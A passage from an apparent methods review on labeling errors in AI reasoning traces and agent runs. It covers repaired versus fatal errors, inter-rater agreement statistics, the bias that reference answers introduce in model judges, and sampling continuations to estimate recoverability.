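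Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators can neither obtain an ideal replacement action nor regenerate the run from it. A failure can also result from several errors together, so correcting any one of them would not prevent it. Yeh and colleagues instead mark every step that was wrong given what came before it, that the agent did not correct later, and that contributed to the failure. A reader can check whether the agent later corrected a step, but deciding whether the step contributed to the failure still requires a causal judgment.

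Barke and colleagues split the annotation into two passes. In the first, annotators read the whole run and mark every failure, including those the agent recovers from, with the step number, a short description and a reason. In the second, they identify the critical failure, the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. They assign the critical failure to one of nine categories, such as misinterpreting a tool's output or inventing information. The dataset includes the full list of failures as well as the critical one.

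One of their examples comes from a run that is also in Who&When, in which the system had to find and read a PDF. In Who&When, the failure is attributed to step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not reliably open the documents. But the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, noticed that information was missing and gave the job to a file-handling agent. That agent saved the PDF under one path and then, at step 33, tried to open a different path that did not exist. Barke and colleagues chose step 33, which fits the two-pass method because the system had found a way around the trouble at step 3.

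They also write that the mistake at step 33 made recovery impossible, but the trace does not show this. The PDF was presumably still on disk, and an agent that listed the folder might have found it. The benchmark similarly defines a critical failure as "unrecoverable", but its annotators look only for one from which the agent "does not recover", and they judge that in hindsight.

An agent may fail to recover from an error that was still recoverable. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, and defined the root cause of a failure as the first mistake that the agent never reverses, provided that the task could still be solved just before it. The study then restarted agents from points up to 25 steps after the root cause, without telling them that anything was wrong. GPT 5.5 completed the task in at least one of three attempts from about 19%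 to 26% of these points, depending on how far past the error it started. By the hindsight definition, the agent had recovered from none of these errors. The result doesn't mean that such errors are easy to recover from, because weaker agents almost never completed the task and allowing three attempts is generous.

Qi and colleagues asked annotators for the fate of every error. Three annotators read 50 failed runs from existing benchmarks and found 381 errors. One error per run was already labeled critical, and the annotators sorted the other 331 as follows:

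| Fate | Evidence the annotator must give | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | The later step that returns to the same matter and replaces the wrong commitment | 205 (61.9%) |
| Persistent | A later step that still relies on the wrong content | 104 (31.4%) |
| Dormant | A reason why nothing later relies on it | 22 (6.6%) |

Most errors in these failed runs were therefore repaired, which is a good reason not to assume the first error explains a failure. In one dormant case, an agent counted two search results where there were four but never used the count. The percentages cover only errors that all three annotators marked independently. They also come from failed runs, so they may not hold for agents in general.

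These fates do not correspond exactly to repaired and fatal errors. An agent that abandons a wrong idea without comment and never returns to the subject has repaired its error, but the error counts as dormant under these rules. A persistent error may or may not be fatal, since a later step can rely on it even if the final result does not. The rules also don't measure how much of the run a repair took. The program that Qi and colleagues built separates out errors that the agent resolved only after using more than half of the run. An agent that spends sixty of its hundred steps fixing a mistake may have too few left to finish.

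Li and colleagues instead work backward. For a failed run, the annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the failure, then identifies the earlier decision that led to it, and continues until the preceding steps contain no error. In trace B, the chain runs from the $9 answer to the discount on $12 and then to the $3 price in step 2. It stops there because step 1 is correct.

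Tracing backward is an efficient way to find a fatal error because the annotator can ignore everything outside the chain that led to the failure, but it also misses the errors that the agent repaired. In one run that Qi and colleagues analyze, a customer wanted to upgrade a flight reservation within a $200 budget. At step 25 the agent agreed to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. The payment then failed, and the agent kept retrying and switching payment methods until it handed the customer to a person. Tracing backward from the failed payments leads to step 25, which the human annotators also chose. Qi and colleagues' program found nine separate errors in the run and judged that the agent had cleanly resolved five of them. Backward tracing would have missed these five, which included a flight search that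 ignored the customer's preferred hours, although the next step still found a suitable flight.

Both directions depend on recognizing the wrong step, which may not look wrong at the time. Among the 602 desktop failures in which the error became evident before the run ended, Hu and colleagues found that it did so a median of 17 steps after it occurred. In 60% of them, the first evidence came at the final step. They built each task so that they knew the correct value at every point, compared the agent's run with those values to find the root cause, and had people verify it. Annotators should use such a reference where one exists, because reading forward until an error is visible will often lead them to the wrong step.

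### When the trace announces a correction

Phrases like "wait, that's wrong" make repairs look easy to find. DeltaBench gives a reason for caution. Its annotators tag each section for four things:

- strategy shift, whether the section tries a new method;
- usefulness, whether it helps lead to the right answer;
- correctness, whether it contains an error;
- reflection, whether the model reconsiders its work and whether it does so correctly.

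He and colleagues found that about 67.8% of the reflections were useless, in the sense that they did not lead to the right answer.

That figure dates from early 2025 and probably overstates how often corrections fail. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and He and colleagues selected traces likely to contain errors. A reflection that fixes one mistake may also count as useless if another mistake makes the answer wrong. Many reflections are only checks, with nothing to correct. These factors may reconcile the figure with Lee and colleagues' finding that, when a model explicitly corrects a statement, the new version is more likely to be sound than the old one.

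Newer figures for computer-use agents measure something different. Hu and colleagues restarted agents after an error, and 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognized the problem, compared with 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified the problem but repaired the damaged files or records only partly or not at all. An agent that writes "I used last year's figures" has not repaired the error if the spreadsheet still contains them.

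Annotators should look for a step that replaces the wrong value or action with the right one, and check that later steps use the correction. They should also record the number of the repaired step next to the repair, because none of the four DeltaBench tags connects an error to its correction. For example, a trace can have an error in section 4 and a correct reflection in section 9 about something else.

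### What the labels cost

Barke and colleagues give the most detailed account of annotation time. Their annotators spent an average of 20 minutes on a customer-service run, 22 on a Flash run or a run from a mixed set of earlier benchmarks, and 24 on a Magentic-One run. The 170 runs took 62.5 hours in total, which corresponds to one annotator per run. Having three annotators label every run would have taken nearly 190 hours.

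Longer runs did not always take longer to annotate. Flash runs, with a median of three steps, took slightly longer than customer-service runs, with a median of 36, though each Flash step contains several smaller ones. Annotators have to understand the instructions, the tools, the policies and what each action should have changed before they can say where a run went wrong. Recording whether an error was repaired or fatal takes more time because the annotator must read to the end of the run, while someone labeling only the first error can stop there.

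Annotation teams have found several ways to save time, each with a disadvantage. Li and colleagues gave each annotator all the runs of a task, usually fifteen, along with the reference solution and access to the environment. The annotator had to learn the task only once, but a misunderstanding could then affect every run. Fan and colleagues showed annotators official solutions and labels proposed by three models, and Qi and colleagues did much the same for a benchmark of 486 failed runs. Such proposals can steer annotators toward a model's mistakes. Fan and colleagues told their annotators to verify every step and, as a check, had a separate group relabel 100 traces without the proposals.

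Model judges are far cheaper than hand annotation. The one-shot version of Barke and colleagues' judge cost about $0.18 a run, or roughly $30 for the whole benchmark. At its best, the judge matched the annotated step in 42.7% of customer-service runs and 36.4% of Magentic-One runs, so it can suggest steps for an annotator to check but can't replace the annotator.

### A rule sheet, applied to traces A and B

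The following rules combine the parts of these procedures that suit labels for repaired and fatal errors.

1. Give one label to each claim or action. If you group steps into sections, keep the step numbers of errors and repairs.
2. Mark an idea as exploration while the solver treats it as open. Mark an error at the first step that asserts the idea or relies on it, and quote what it contradicts.
3. Mark a later step that relies on an error as dependent, and give the number of the step with the error.
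4. Read to the end and give each error one fate. If it is repaired, cite the step that replaces it and, for an agent, check that the damage is gone too. If it is fatal, list the steps that lead from the error to the wrong result. If it is neither, say why no wrong result depends on it. Use "unclear" when the trace does not settle the question.
5. Do not call an error unrecoverable because the solver failed to recover. Keep that word for an action that nobody can reverse and that conflicts with the goal.

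| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 pens are 4 groups | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Each group costs $3, so $12 | Error: the problem says 3 for $2. Repaired at step 4 | Error: the problem says 3 for $2. Fatal: step 3 discounts the $12, and the answer is $9 |
| 3. 25% off leaves $9 | Dependent on step 2 | Dependent on step 2 |
| 4. Wait, a group costs $2, so $8 | Correct, repairs step 2 | |
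| 5. 25% off leaves $6 | Correct | |

If step 3 is marked as dependent, the annotator doesn't have to decide whether correct arithmetic on a wrong number is right or wrong. Step 5 applies the discount to $8, which confirms the repair. If trace A had corrected the price in step 4 but still ended with $9 as its answer, step 2 would be fatal despite the "wait".

A small change of wording can move the error to another step. If step 2 read "if each group cost $3, that would be $12", it would be exploration, and the error in trace B would begin at step 3, which takes 25% off the $12 as if it were the real price.

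The data should have one column for whether a step is correct and another for whether its error is repaired or fatal. Step 2 is equally wrong in both traces, so a scorer trained to detect false steps needs the same correctness label for it in both, and only the second column should differ.

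## How far human raters agree

Two annotators can follow the same rule sheet and still label an error differently. One may read "maybe a group costs $3" as exploration, and the other as a claim. If this happens often, the labels depend as much on the annotator as on the trace. To check for this, researchers have several people label the same traces independently and count how often they agree. The raw count can mislead because raters agree on some labels by chance.

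### Kappa, with a worked case

Suppose two raters sort 100 errors into recoverable and fatal, treating the two as alternatives, as many labeling schemes do.

| | Rater 2: recoverable | Rater 2: fatal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: recoverable | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater 1: fatal | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 errors, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But each rater calls 70% of the errors recoverable. If both had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "recoverable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and "fatal" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Chance alone would therefore produce an agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters got from chance toward perfect agreement. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on web agents, gives the formula:

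κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the 100 errors, kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect".

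Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the labels are spread. In *Hippo*, two people checked 200 traces and agreed on 97.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.95. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the sample was split almost evenly between two labels. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators decided which of 17 error codes applied to each agent trace. They agreed on 86.8% of these yes-or-no decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. That implies chance agreement of about 75%, presumably because most codes do not apply to most traces. In *AVCORP* (2026), an annotator and a model judge agreed on 199 of 200 decisions about a criterion that nearly every trace passed, yet kappa was 0 because chance agreement was also 99.5%.

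Chance agreement is much lower when raters choose one step from a long trace. Two people who pick steps at random in a 30-step run will match about once in 30 tries, so kappa is close to the raw agreement. A kappa of 0.67 for the location of an error therefore means that raters matched about two-thirds of the time. For a two-way label with the 70/30 split above, the same kappa would mean that they matched 86% of the time. Kappas for different kinds of label are hard to compare without the raw agreement.

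### A physics study that measured each judgment separately

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues shows which judgments people find hard. They selected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, keeping those that needed several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to 79 questions, which gave 237 traces in which any errors were the models' own.

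Each trace has one label for whether the final answer is correct and another for the first step that contains an error. An error is a step that commits to a false claim about the problem, about the physics or mathematics, or about the trace's own earlier reasoning. Leaving out a derivation is not an error, and neither is a plausible claim with incomplete support. A false side remark counts as an error even if nothing depends on it, and so does a false claim that the solver later repairs.

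The exploration rule follows from this definition. A solver may propose an approach, test it and drop it without making an error, but a false claim made along the way is still an error. If a solver tries conservation of energy and then abandons it, the annotator marks a step only if it applies the law incorrectly. In the pen problem, "suppose a group costs $3" would pass, but "suppose a group costs $3, so four groups cost $15" would not.

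Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step because identifying the step most responsible for the outcome requires another, less reliable judgment about causes. In an example from their instructions to annotators, a solver says in step 2 that a body fell from height 2R when the problem says R, and uses 2R consistently from then on. In step 7, the solver separately uses a wrong displacement, which determines the numerical answer. Annotators label step 2. This rule makes it easier for them to agree, but it does not identify the fatal error.

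In a pilot of the scheme, the lead author labeled nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently scored 18 other traces. The table gives the share of annotator pairs that agreed, uncorrected for chance.

| Judgment | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step has the first error? (exact match) | 0.434 |
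| Which step has the first error? (within one step) | 0.643 |

Raters mostly agreed that something was wrong, but fewer than half the pairs named the same step. Agreement rises if answers one step apart also count as matches, though some of the gain is chance. In a ten-step trace, two people choosing at random would pick the same step 10% of the time and land within one step of each other 28% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) is roughly 0.37 for exact matches and 0.50 for matches within one step, so some of the disagreements were probably about neighboring steps.

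Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement when the annotators discussed their labels. The pilot led to the rule above, so agreement may have been better in the main study. Yeadon and colleagues also dropped two labels that the pilot had shown to be useless. One was a coherence rating, which had the same value in 92.2% of judgments, so raw agreement on it would have been high even though it carried almost no information. The other was the type of error, where two categories accounted for 74.5% of the judgments.

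In the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 traces, and two models debated every trace and produced their own labels. In the traces that both covered, the two sets of labels matched on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. Where both named a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.43. These figures compare people with models, so they do not show how much the physicists would have agreed with one another.

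The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 83 traces have a wrong answer and 154 have a correct one, but 24 of the 154 contain an error in the reasoning. The lead author decided a label for 42 traces, including 16 of those 24.

### What became of the errors in the 24 traces

The errors in these 24 traces had four different roles:

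- Eight were in an exploratory branch, or the solver explicitly repaired them. In one trace, the solver claimed that a quantity called the Choi rank was 1, and several steps later calculated the correct value.
- Seven concerned side claims that the question did not ask about.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that left the answer unchanged. In one, the same wrong factor entered a formula twice and multiplied out to 1.
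- Two were failures in the argument for the answer itself. One question asked whether fitting a mute to a violin bridge raises or lowers a certain frequency. The solver argued that an amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but not for that reason.

In 22 of the 24 traces, the answer did not depend on the false claim. But Yeadon and colleagues report no agreement figure for this sorting, and they warn that the self-repaired errors are especially sensitive to the exploration rule. Under a rule that did not treat false claims in abandoned branches as errors, some of these traces would count as error-free.

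### How knowing the answer affects a judge

Annotators usually know how a trace ended, and often have the correct answer too. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators official solutions, and Qi and colleagues gave theirs details of the failing tests. The process that produced the physics labels also had access to the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could make subtle errors easier to miss when a trace's answer is right.

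Eight model judges looked for the first error in each trace, once without the reference answer and once with it. Seeing the reference answer raised the share of wrong-answer traces that they flagged by 0.30 on average. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a hidden error, the share changed by −0.08, with a confidence interval of −0.20 to +0.03. A judge who sees that the final answer is wrong knows that an error exists without reading the reasoning, but has to check the reasoning when the answer is right.

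They then gave seven of the models 82 unchanged traces with wrong answers, along with instructions that presented each trace's wrong answer as known to be correct. The share of traces flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer and 0.389 lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error without help. It passed the trace as error-free in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true answer.

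The swap also made judges flag sound reasoning. When the instructions presented another model's wrong answer as correct for 50 traces with no errors in the reference labels, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a specific step in the reasoning instead of the conclusion. Even judges that did well without an answer were affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the wrong-answer traces when given no answer, but 27% when the instructions presented the wrong answer as correct.

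The study did not try the swap on people, who may be harder to mislead. But wrong reference answers are common enough to matter. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. Annotators can protect themselves by marking errors before they see the reference answer. They need the outcome only afterward, to decide which errors were fatal.

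### Agreement on the critical step of agent runs

Studies of agents usually have raters identify the step that caused the failure, a judgment the physics study avoided. Even so, their agreement figures are higher than the physics study's 0.434.

| Study | What the raters labeled | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Critical step | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | 400 runs, three raters each, model drafts in view |
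| Qi and colleagues, coding | Critical step | Fleiss' kappa 0.674 | The same, on 86 of 110 runs |
| Li and colleagues | Earliest decision behind the failure | Cohen's kappa 0.73 | Random 15% of runs, authors as raters |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) | Step where the failure originates | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 | Before any discussion |
| Fan and colleagues | Every step, as +1, 0 or −1 | Cohen's kappa 0.767 | Official solutions and model labels in view |
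| Barke and colleagues | Category of the failure | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.89 | 30 runs, three raters |

The customer-service runs average 29 steps and the coding runs 120, which probably explains much of the difference between the two figures from Qi and colleagues. In customer service, the critical step also tends to break a written policy or ignore something the customer said, so a rater can point to a sentence it contradicts.

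The 0.73 from Li and colleagues measures agreement among people who wrote the guidelines they applied, so newly trained outsiders might agree less. The 0.64 in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* may be the most representative figure for this task, because it measures agreement among three annotators working independently, before they discussed uncertain cases. They agreed somewhat more on which agent in a multi-agent system was responsible, with an alpha of 0.72.

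When Barke and colleagues explain how they calculated their agreement figure of 0.89, they present it as evidence that annotators used the nine failure categories consistently. They give no separate figure for the critical step there, although their introduction suggests that 0.89 covers it by putting the number beside "step localization and failure attribution". Annotators probably agreed on the step fairly often, because those who chose different steps would often have chosen different categories too. That inference is weak, because two different steps can fall into one category, and misreading a tool's output alone accounts for about a third of the failures in the Flash and Magentic-One runs.

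Raters do not always agree so well on a category. Qi and colleagues had raters choose the critical step and record whether it contradicted the task, the earlier history or itself. On the customer-service runs, kappa was 0.91 for the choice of step but only 0.41 for the type of contradiction.

Fan and colleagues had raters label every step, not only the one that mattered most. Raw agreement was 89.1%, and the kappa of 0.767 implies that about 53% agreement would be expected by chance. The rule that steps depending on an error are also wrong probably affects agreement. Two raters who agree on an error at step 3 and on which steps depend on it will also agree on those steps, while raters who disagree about step 3 may disagree on all of them. The 8,509 step labels therefore contain far fewer than 8,509 independent judgments.

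### Process and outcome

Raters find it harder to agree on whether an agent behaved well than on whether it succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an automatic verifier for web agents and compared its verdicts with those of human raters. For each of 106 runs, the raters judged the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They also judged the process by how well the agent had carried out the task, without penalizing it for obstacles outside its control. An agent that found the right product but was blocked by a login wall would fail on outcome but could still get full marks for process.

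Before seeing the verifier's verdict, two raters agreed on outcome with a kappa of 0.57 and on yes-or-no judgments of process with a kappa of 0.45. They also gave each run a process score from 0 to 1. When Rosset and colleagues counted scores of at least 0.8 as successes, kappa fell to 0.36. The underlying scores were closer than this suggests, with a correlation of 0.62 and an average difference of 0.21. The cutoff gives opposite labels to similar scores, such as 0.75 and 0.85.

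Raters can agree even more closely on outcome labels when tasks have explicit criteria. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests agents on the CUA-Recovery tasks and reports kappas from 0.77 to 0.88 for annotators' agreement on whether an agent completed the whole task. The annotators also marked the step that caused each failure, but the agreement table covers only completion.

### What raises the figures

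Dropping runs on which raters disagree raises the measured agreement. Qi and colleagues collected labels for 110 coding runs and kept the 86 on which at least two of three raters chose the same step. When all three raters choose the same step, all three pairs agree, and when only two do, one pair in three agrees. The reported pairwise agreement of 66.7% on the 86 runs therefore means that the raters were unanimous on about 43 of them and split two to one on the other 43. No pair agreed on the 24 discarded runs.

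With those 24 runs restored, pairwise agreement falls to about 52%, and kappa would be close to that because raters rarely choose the same step by chance. All three raters chose the same step in only about 39% of the original 110 runs. Dropping the 24 runs makes sense for a benchmark, which needs an answer to score against. But the 0.674 covers only the runs that people could label, and a team labeling every failure it meets should expect a kappa nearer 0.5.

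Raters can also agree because they start from the same model-written draft. In Zhao and colleagues' study of failed coding runs, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two of four annotators then reviewed each run and finalized its labels. Their kappa was 0.83 for the root cause and at least 0.94 for the three points in time that they marked. Both annotators saw the same draft, so if each accepted it wherever it looked plausible, they would agree even on runs where they would have chosen different steps without it. How often they overruled the draft would be more informative than how often they agreed.

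Fan and colleagues and Qi and colleagues address this worry by comparing the final labels with the models' suggestions. In Fan and colleagues' study, the labels matched each of three models between 66.9% and 72.1% of the time. In Qi and colleagues' study, the match ranged from 31.4% to 76.8%, depending on the model and the type of run. These figures show that no single model determined the labels, but they don't rule out anchoring, because a rater who always adopted one of the three suggestions could produce the same numbers. Neither paper reports how often raters chose a label that no model had proposed. Fan and colleagues also introduced the references partly to raise agreement, because pilot studies had shown that raters were less consistent on complex tasks.

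Rosset and colleagues measured how a machine's opinion influences human raters. The raters first gave their own labels, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise them. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. Kappa between the raters and the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Collecting labels only at this second stage would have greatly overstated the verifier's agreement with raters working alone.

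The two raters' agreement with each other barely changed after they saw the verdict. Their disagreements fell from 22 runs to 18, but kappa dropped from 0.57 to 0.53 because they labeled more runs "failure", which raised chance agreement from about 52% to about 64%.

Labels that raters revise after seeing the verifier's evidence may well be more accurate. One rater described approving the car an agent had picked as the cheapest, because the agent had set the search filters correctly, until the verifier's output showed a cheaper listing in the same results. But revised labels can't independently confirm the verifier's judgments, so it helps to collect a label before raters see its output.

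### Agreement on recoverability itself

None of these studies measured whether people agree that an error was recoverable, meaning that the solver still had a real chance of success after making it. Two come close by measuring agreement on what happened to an error afterward.

The closest evidence on this distinction is a pilot study by Qi and colleagues, in which three computer science undergraduates labeled 331 errors as repaired, persistent or dormant. Fleiss' kappa was 0.378, lower than the 0.538 for identifying the errors. Given the final shares of the three labels, chance agreement would be about 49%, so a kappa of 0.378 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 68%. The raters judged only errors that all three had already identified, so agreement on less obvious errors would probably be lower.

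It is also unclear how the disagreements were resolved. Qi and colleagues state that they kept a label for an error's fate only when all three raters agreed, but the published counts add up to all 331 errors, which is impossible if the raters still disagreed on many of them. The kappa presumably measures agreement before a further round of review. This makes the 61.9% of errors counted as repaired a less certain figure.

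In the other study, by Zhao and colleagues, annotators marked the step after which they saw no further recovery. Their weighted kappa of at least 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks that people can locate the point of no return, because a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. If the marked steps had a standard deviation of 15 and the credit shrank with the square of the distance, a kappa of 0.94 would be compatible with two raters typically being about five steps apart. In these runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the last chance of recovery was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap. Raters could therefore score above 0.94 and still disagree on whether the agent had any chance to recover. They also worked from a model's draft and knew that every run had failed.

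Raters could agree perfectly on whether a solver recovered from an error and still not have measured whether the error was recoverable, because they see only one of the ways the trace could have continued. To measure agreement on recoverability, a study would have to show each rater the trace only up to and including the error, then ask how likely the solver was to succeed from there.

When agreement is as low as a kappa of 0.378, teams labeling whether errors were repaired can keep every rater's answer. A majority vote would give the same "repaired" label to an error on which all three raters agreed and to one on which they split two to one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that disagreement over why an agent system failed can reflect real ambiguity in the run, and its benchmark preserves the different views.

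## Estimating the chance of recovery by sampling continuations

To estimate a solver's chance of recovering from an error, researchers cut the trace right after the error and have the solver finish it many times. The fraction of completions that reach the correct answer estimates the prefix value V.

The procedure keeps only the problem and every step up to the cut. The solver continues from there K times, with the same prompt and sampling settings and no more tokens than it had left in the original run. The continuations differ because the solver picks each token partly at random. The procedure then compares each final answer with the known correct one.

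### Soft and hard estimates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced this procedure as a way to label reasoning steps without human annotators. They turned the K outcomes into a label in two ways:

soft estimate = (number of correct continuations) / K

hard estimate = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, and 0 if none is

The table shows both applied to trace A, where the price of a group of pens is given as $3 in step 2 and corrected to $2 in step 4. The counts are invented, with K = 8.

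| Step of trace A | Correct continuations | Soft estimate | Hard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 pens are 4 groups | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2. Each group costs $3, so $12 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3. 25% off leaves $9 | 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 4. Wait, a group costs $2, so $8 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5. 25% off leaves $6 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |

Under the hard estimate, every step counts as correct, including the false price. This mislabels the price but correctly indicates that the error was recoverable, because the solver could still reach $6 after step 2. Trace B shares steps 1 to 3 with trace A, so the same samples determine the labels for both. All of trace B's steps would also get a 1, even though it ends with the wrong answer of $9. The soft estimate does fall at steps 2 and 3, reflecting the damage.

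When models seldom revised their work, the hard estimate was a reasonable proxy for whether a step was correct. Wang and colleagues used LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, to write eight continuations per step for their training data. They also compared sampled labels with human labels for 160 steps. With four continuations per step, 86% of the labels matched. With more than four, more wrong steps received a positive label.

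Additional continuations produce more false positives because the hard estimate is 1 if any continuation succeeds. If the solver succeeds 10% of the time after a bad step, the hard estimate will be 1 in 34% of cases with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. A hard label therefore means little unless K is known. Additional continuations bring the soft estimate closer to V, so it is the better measure of recoverability.

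### How many continuations are enough

Small samples are most misleading when every continuation fails. If the true success rate is 10%, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that eight continuations all fail, and a labeler would then mark a recoverable error as fatal.

The Wilson score interval, a standard way to put error bars on a proportion, gives the highest V that is still plausible. When there are no successes, its one-sided 95% upper bound is

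z² / (K + z²), with z = 1.645

| Continuations | Chance that all fail if V is 0.10 | Upper bound on V if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 43% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 19% | 0.14 |
| 24 | 8% | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 0.04 |

Eight failures in a row are thus compatible with a solver that would recover a quarter of the time. To show that V is below 0.15, the level under which Shen and colleagues treat a coding agent's run as lost, a labeler needs at least 16 continuations, all failures, using the approximate Wilson bound, or 19 using an exact binomial calculation. Even 16 will often be too few for a nearly hopeless prefix. If V is 0.05, at least one of 16 continuations succeeds 56% of the time, and a single success raises the upper bound to 0.24.

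Mid-range estimates are noisy too. After step 2 of trace A, five of eight continuations succeeded, which gives an estimate of 0.63 with a two-sided 95% Wilson interval from 0.31 to 0.86. The count is therefore consistent with the V of 0.40 assumed earlier.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) sampled four continuations at each cut and counted a cut as solved if at least three succeeded. A solver with a true success rate of 50% passes that test 31% of the time. Bulut therefore sampled four more continuations at each of 148 ambiguous cuts, where between one and three had succeeded. In the pooled results, 55 cuts had at most two successes out of eight, 38 had at least six, and 55 had three to five. Some of those last 55 may be in the middle only because the cuts were selected for middling results. But on the four new continuations alone, 58% of the cuts again had one to three successes,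 so many of these prefixes probably have an intermediate V. The data don't support labeling them either "recoverable" or "unrecoverable".

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) call a prefix recoverable if its success rate, or that of any later prefix in the same trace, is above 0.1. This threshold allows for sampling noise, since one lucky success in 16 continuations gives a rate of only 0.06. They include later prefixes because an estimate of zero is often followed by a higher one. For the same reason, they don't pick the step with the lowest estimate, which rarely matched the step where their rule places the loss of recoverability.

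Their rule has its own bias, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose V has fallen to 0.05 and stays there for ten more cuts, with eight continuations sampled at each. There is a 98% chance that at least one cut shows a success, and one success in eight gives an estimate of 0.125, which is above the threshold. The trace would then look recoverable for longer than it was. Subhnil and colleagues sampled some prefixes again with 16 continuations, which reduces the bias. The bias may partly explain their finding that recovery was usually lost late in the trace.

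### Searching token by token

To find the exact token at which a trace goes wrong, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, sampled 64 continuations after each token of failed traces written by Llama-3-8B. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded, provided that fewer than 5% succeeded after every later token. They found a critical token in all 100 failed traces on competition problems and in 99 of 100 on grade-school problems. This is unsurprising, because V must reach zero somewhere in a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

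In 65 of the grade-school traces and 87 of the competition traces, the critical token was not the one that human annotators had marked as containing the actual error.

| Position of the critical token | Grade-school traces | Competition traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before the marked error | 33 | 56 |
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| After the marked error | 32 | 31 |

When the critical token came after the error, the solver still sometimes reached the right answer from a prefix containing the error. About a third of these errors were therefore recoverable when the solver made them, although every trace failed. When the critical token came before the error, the solver had almost no chance of reaching the right answer even before it wrote anything visibly false. Labeling the visible error as the fatal step puts the label too early in the first case and too late in the second.

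Lin and colleagues then forced the solver to write a different token in place of the critical one. About 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of the traces had at least one success in 64 attempts.

The critical token marks the point where the last chance disappears, which may be long after most of it has gone. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked instead for sudden drops. They also sampled 64 continuations after each token, and called a token a cliff if the success rate fell by more than

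0.1 + 1.645 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the rates before and after the token. The second term makes the test stricter where the estimates are noisier. In practice, the rate has to fall by at least 0.18 to 0.24, depending on where it starts. They applied the test to 1,610 traces from seven small open models and found 709 cliffs in 358 traces.

A cliff often isn't fatal. Of the 358 traces with a cliff, 32.4% still ended in the right answer, and the share was higher for the larger models within both the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In one trace by Qwen3-4B on an AIME problem, the estimated success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16. The rate rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic. Neither cliff was at the miscalculated number, 443.

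To check that cliffs matter, Ko and colleagues took the failed traces and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. These samples were independent of the ones used to find the cliffs, so the gap shows that many cliffs are real. The gap almost vanished in a few other settings, such as Qwen3-4B on the same problems, where the rates were 38% and 36%, though from only four traces.

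Some of the cliffs must be noise, and a short calculation shows why. V before a token is the average of V after each token the solver might write next, weighted by how likely the solver is to write it. If the solver writes a particular token with probability q, then

V before ≤ q × V after + (1 − q)

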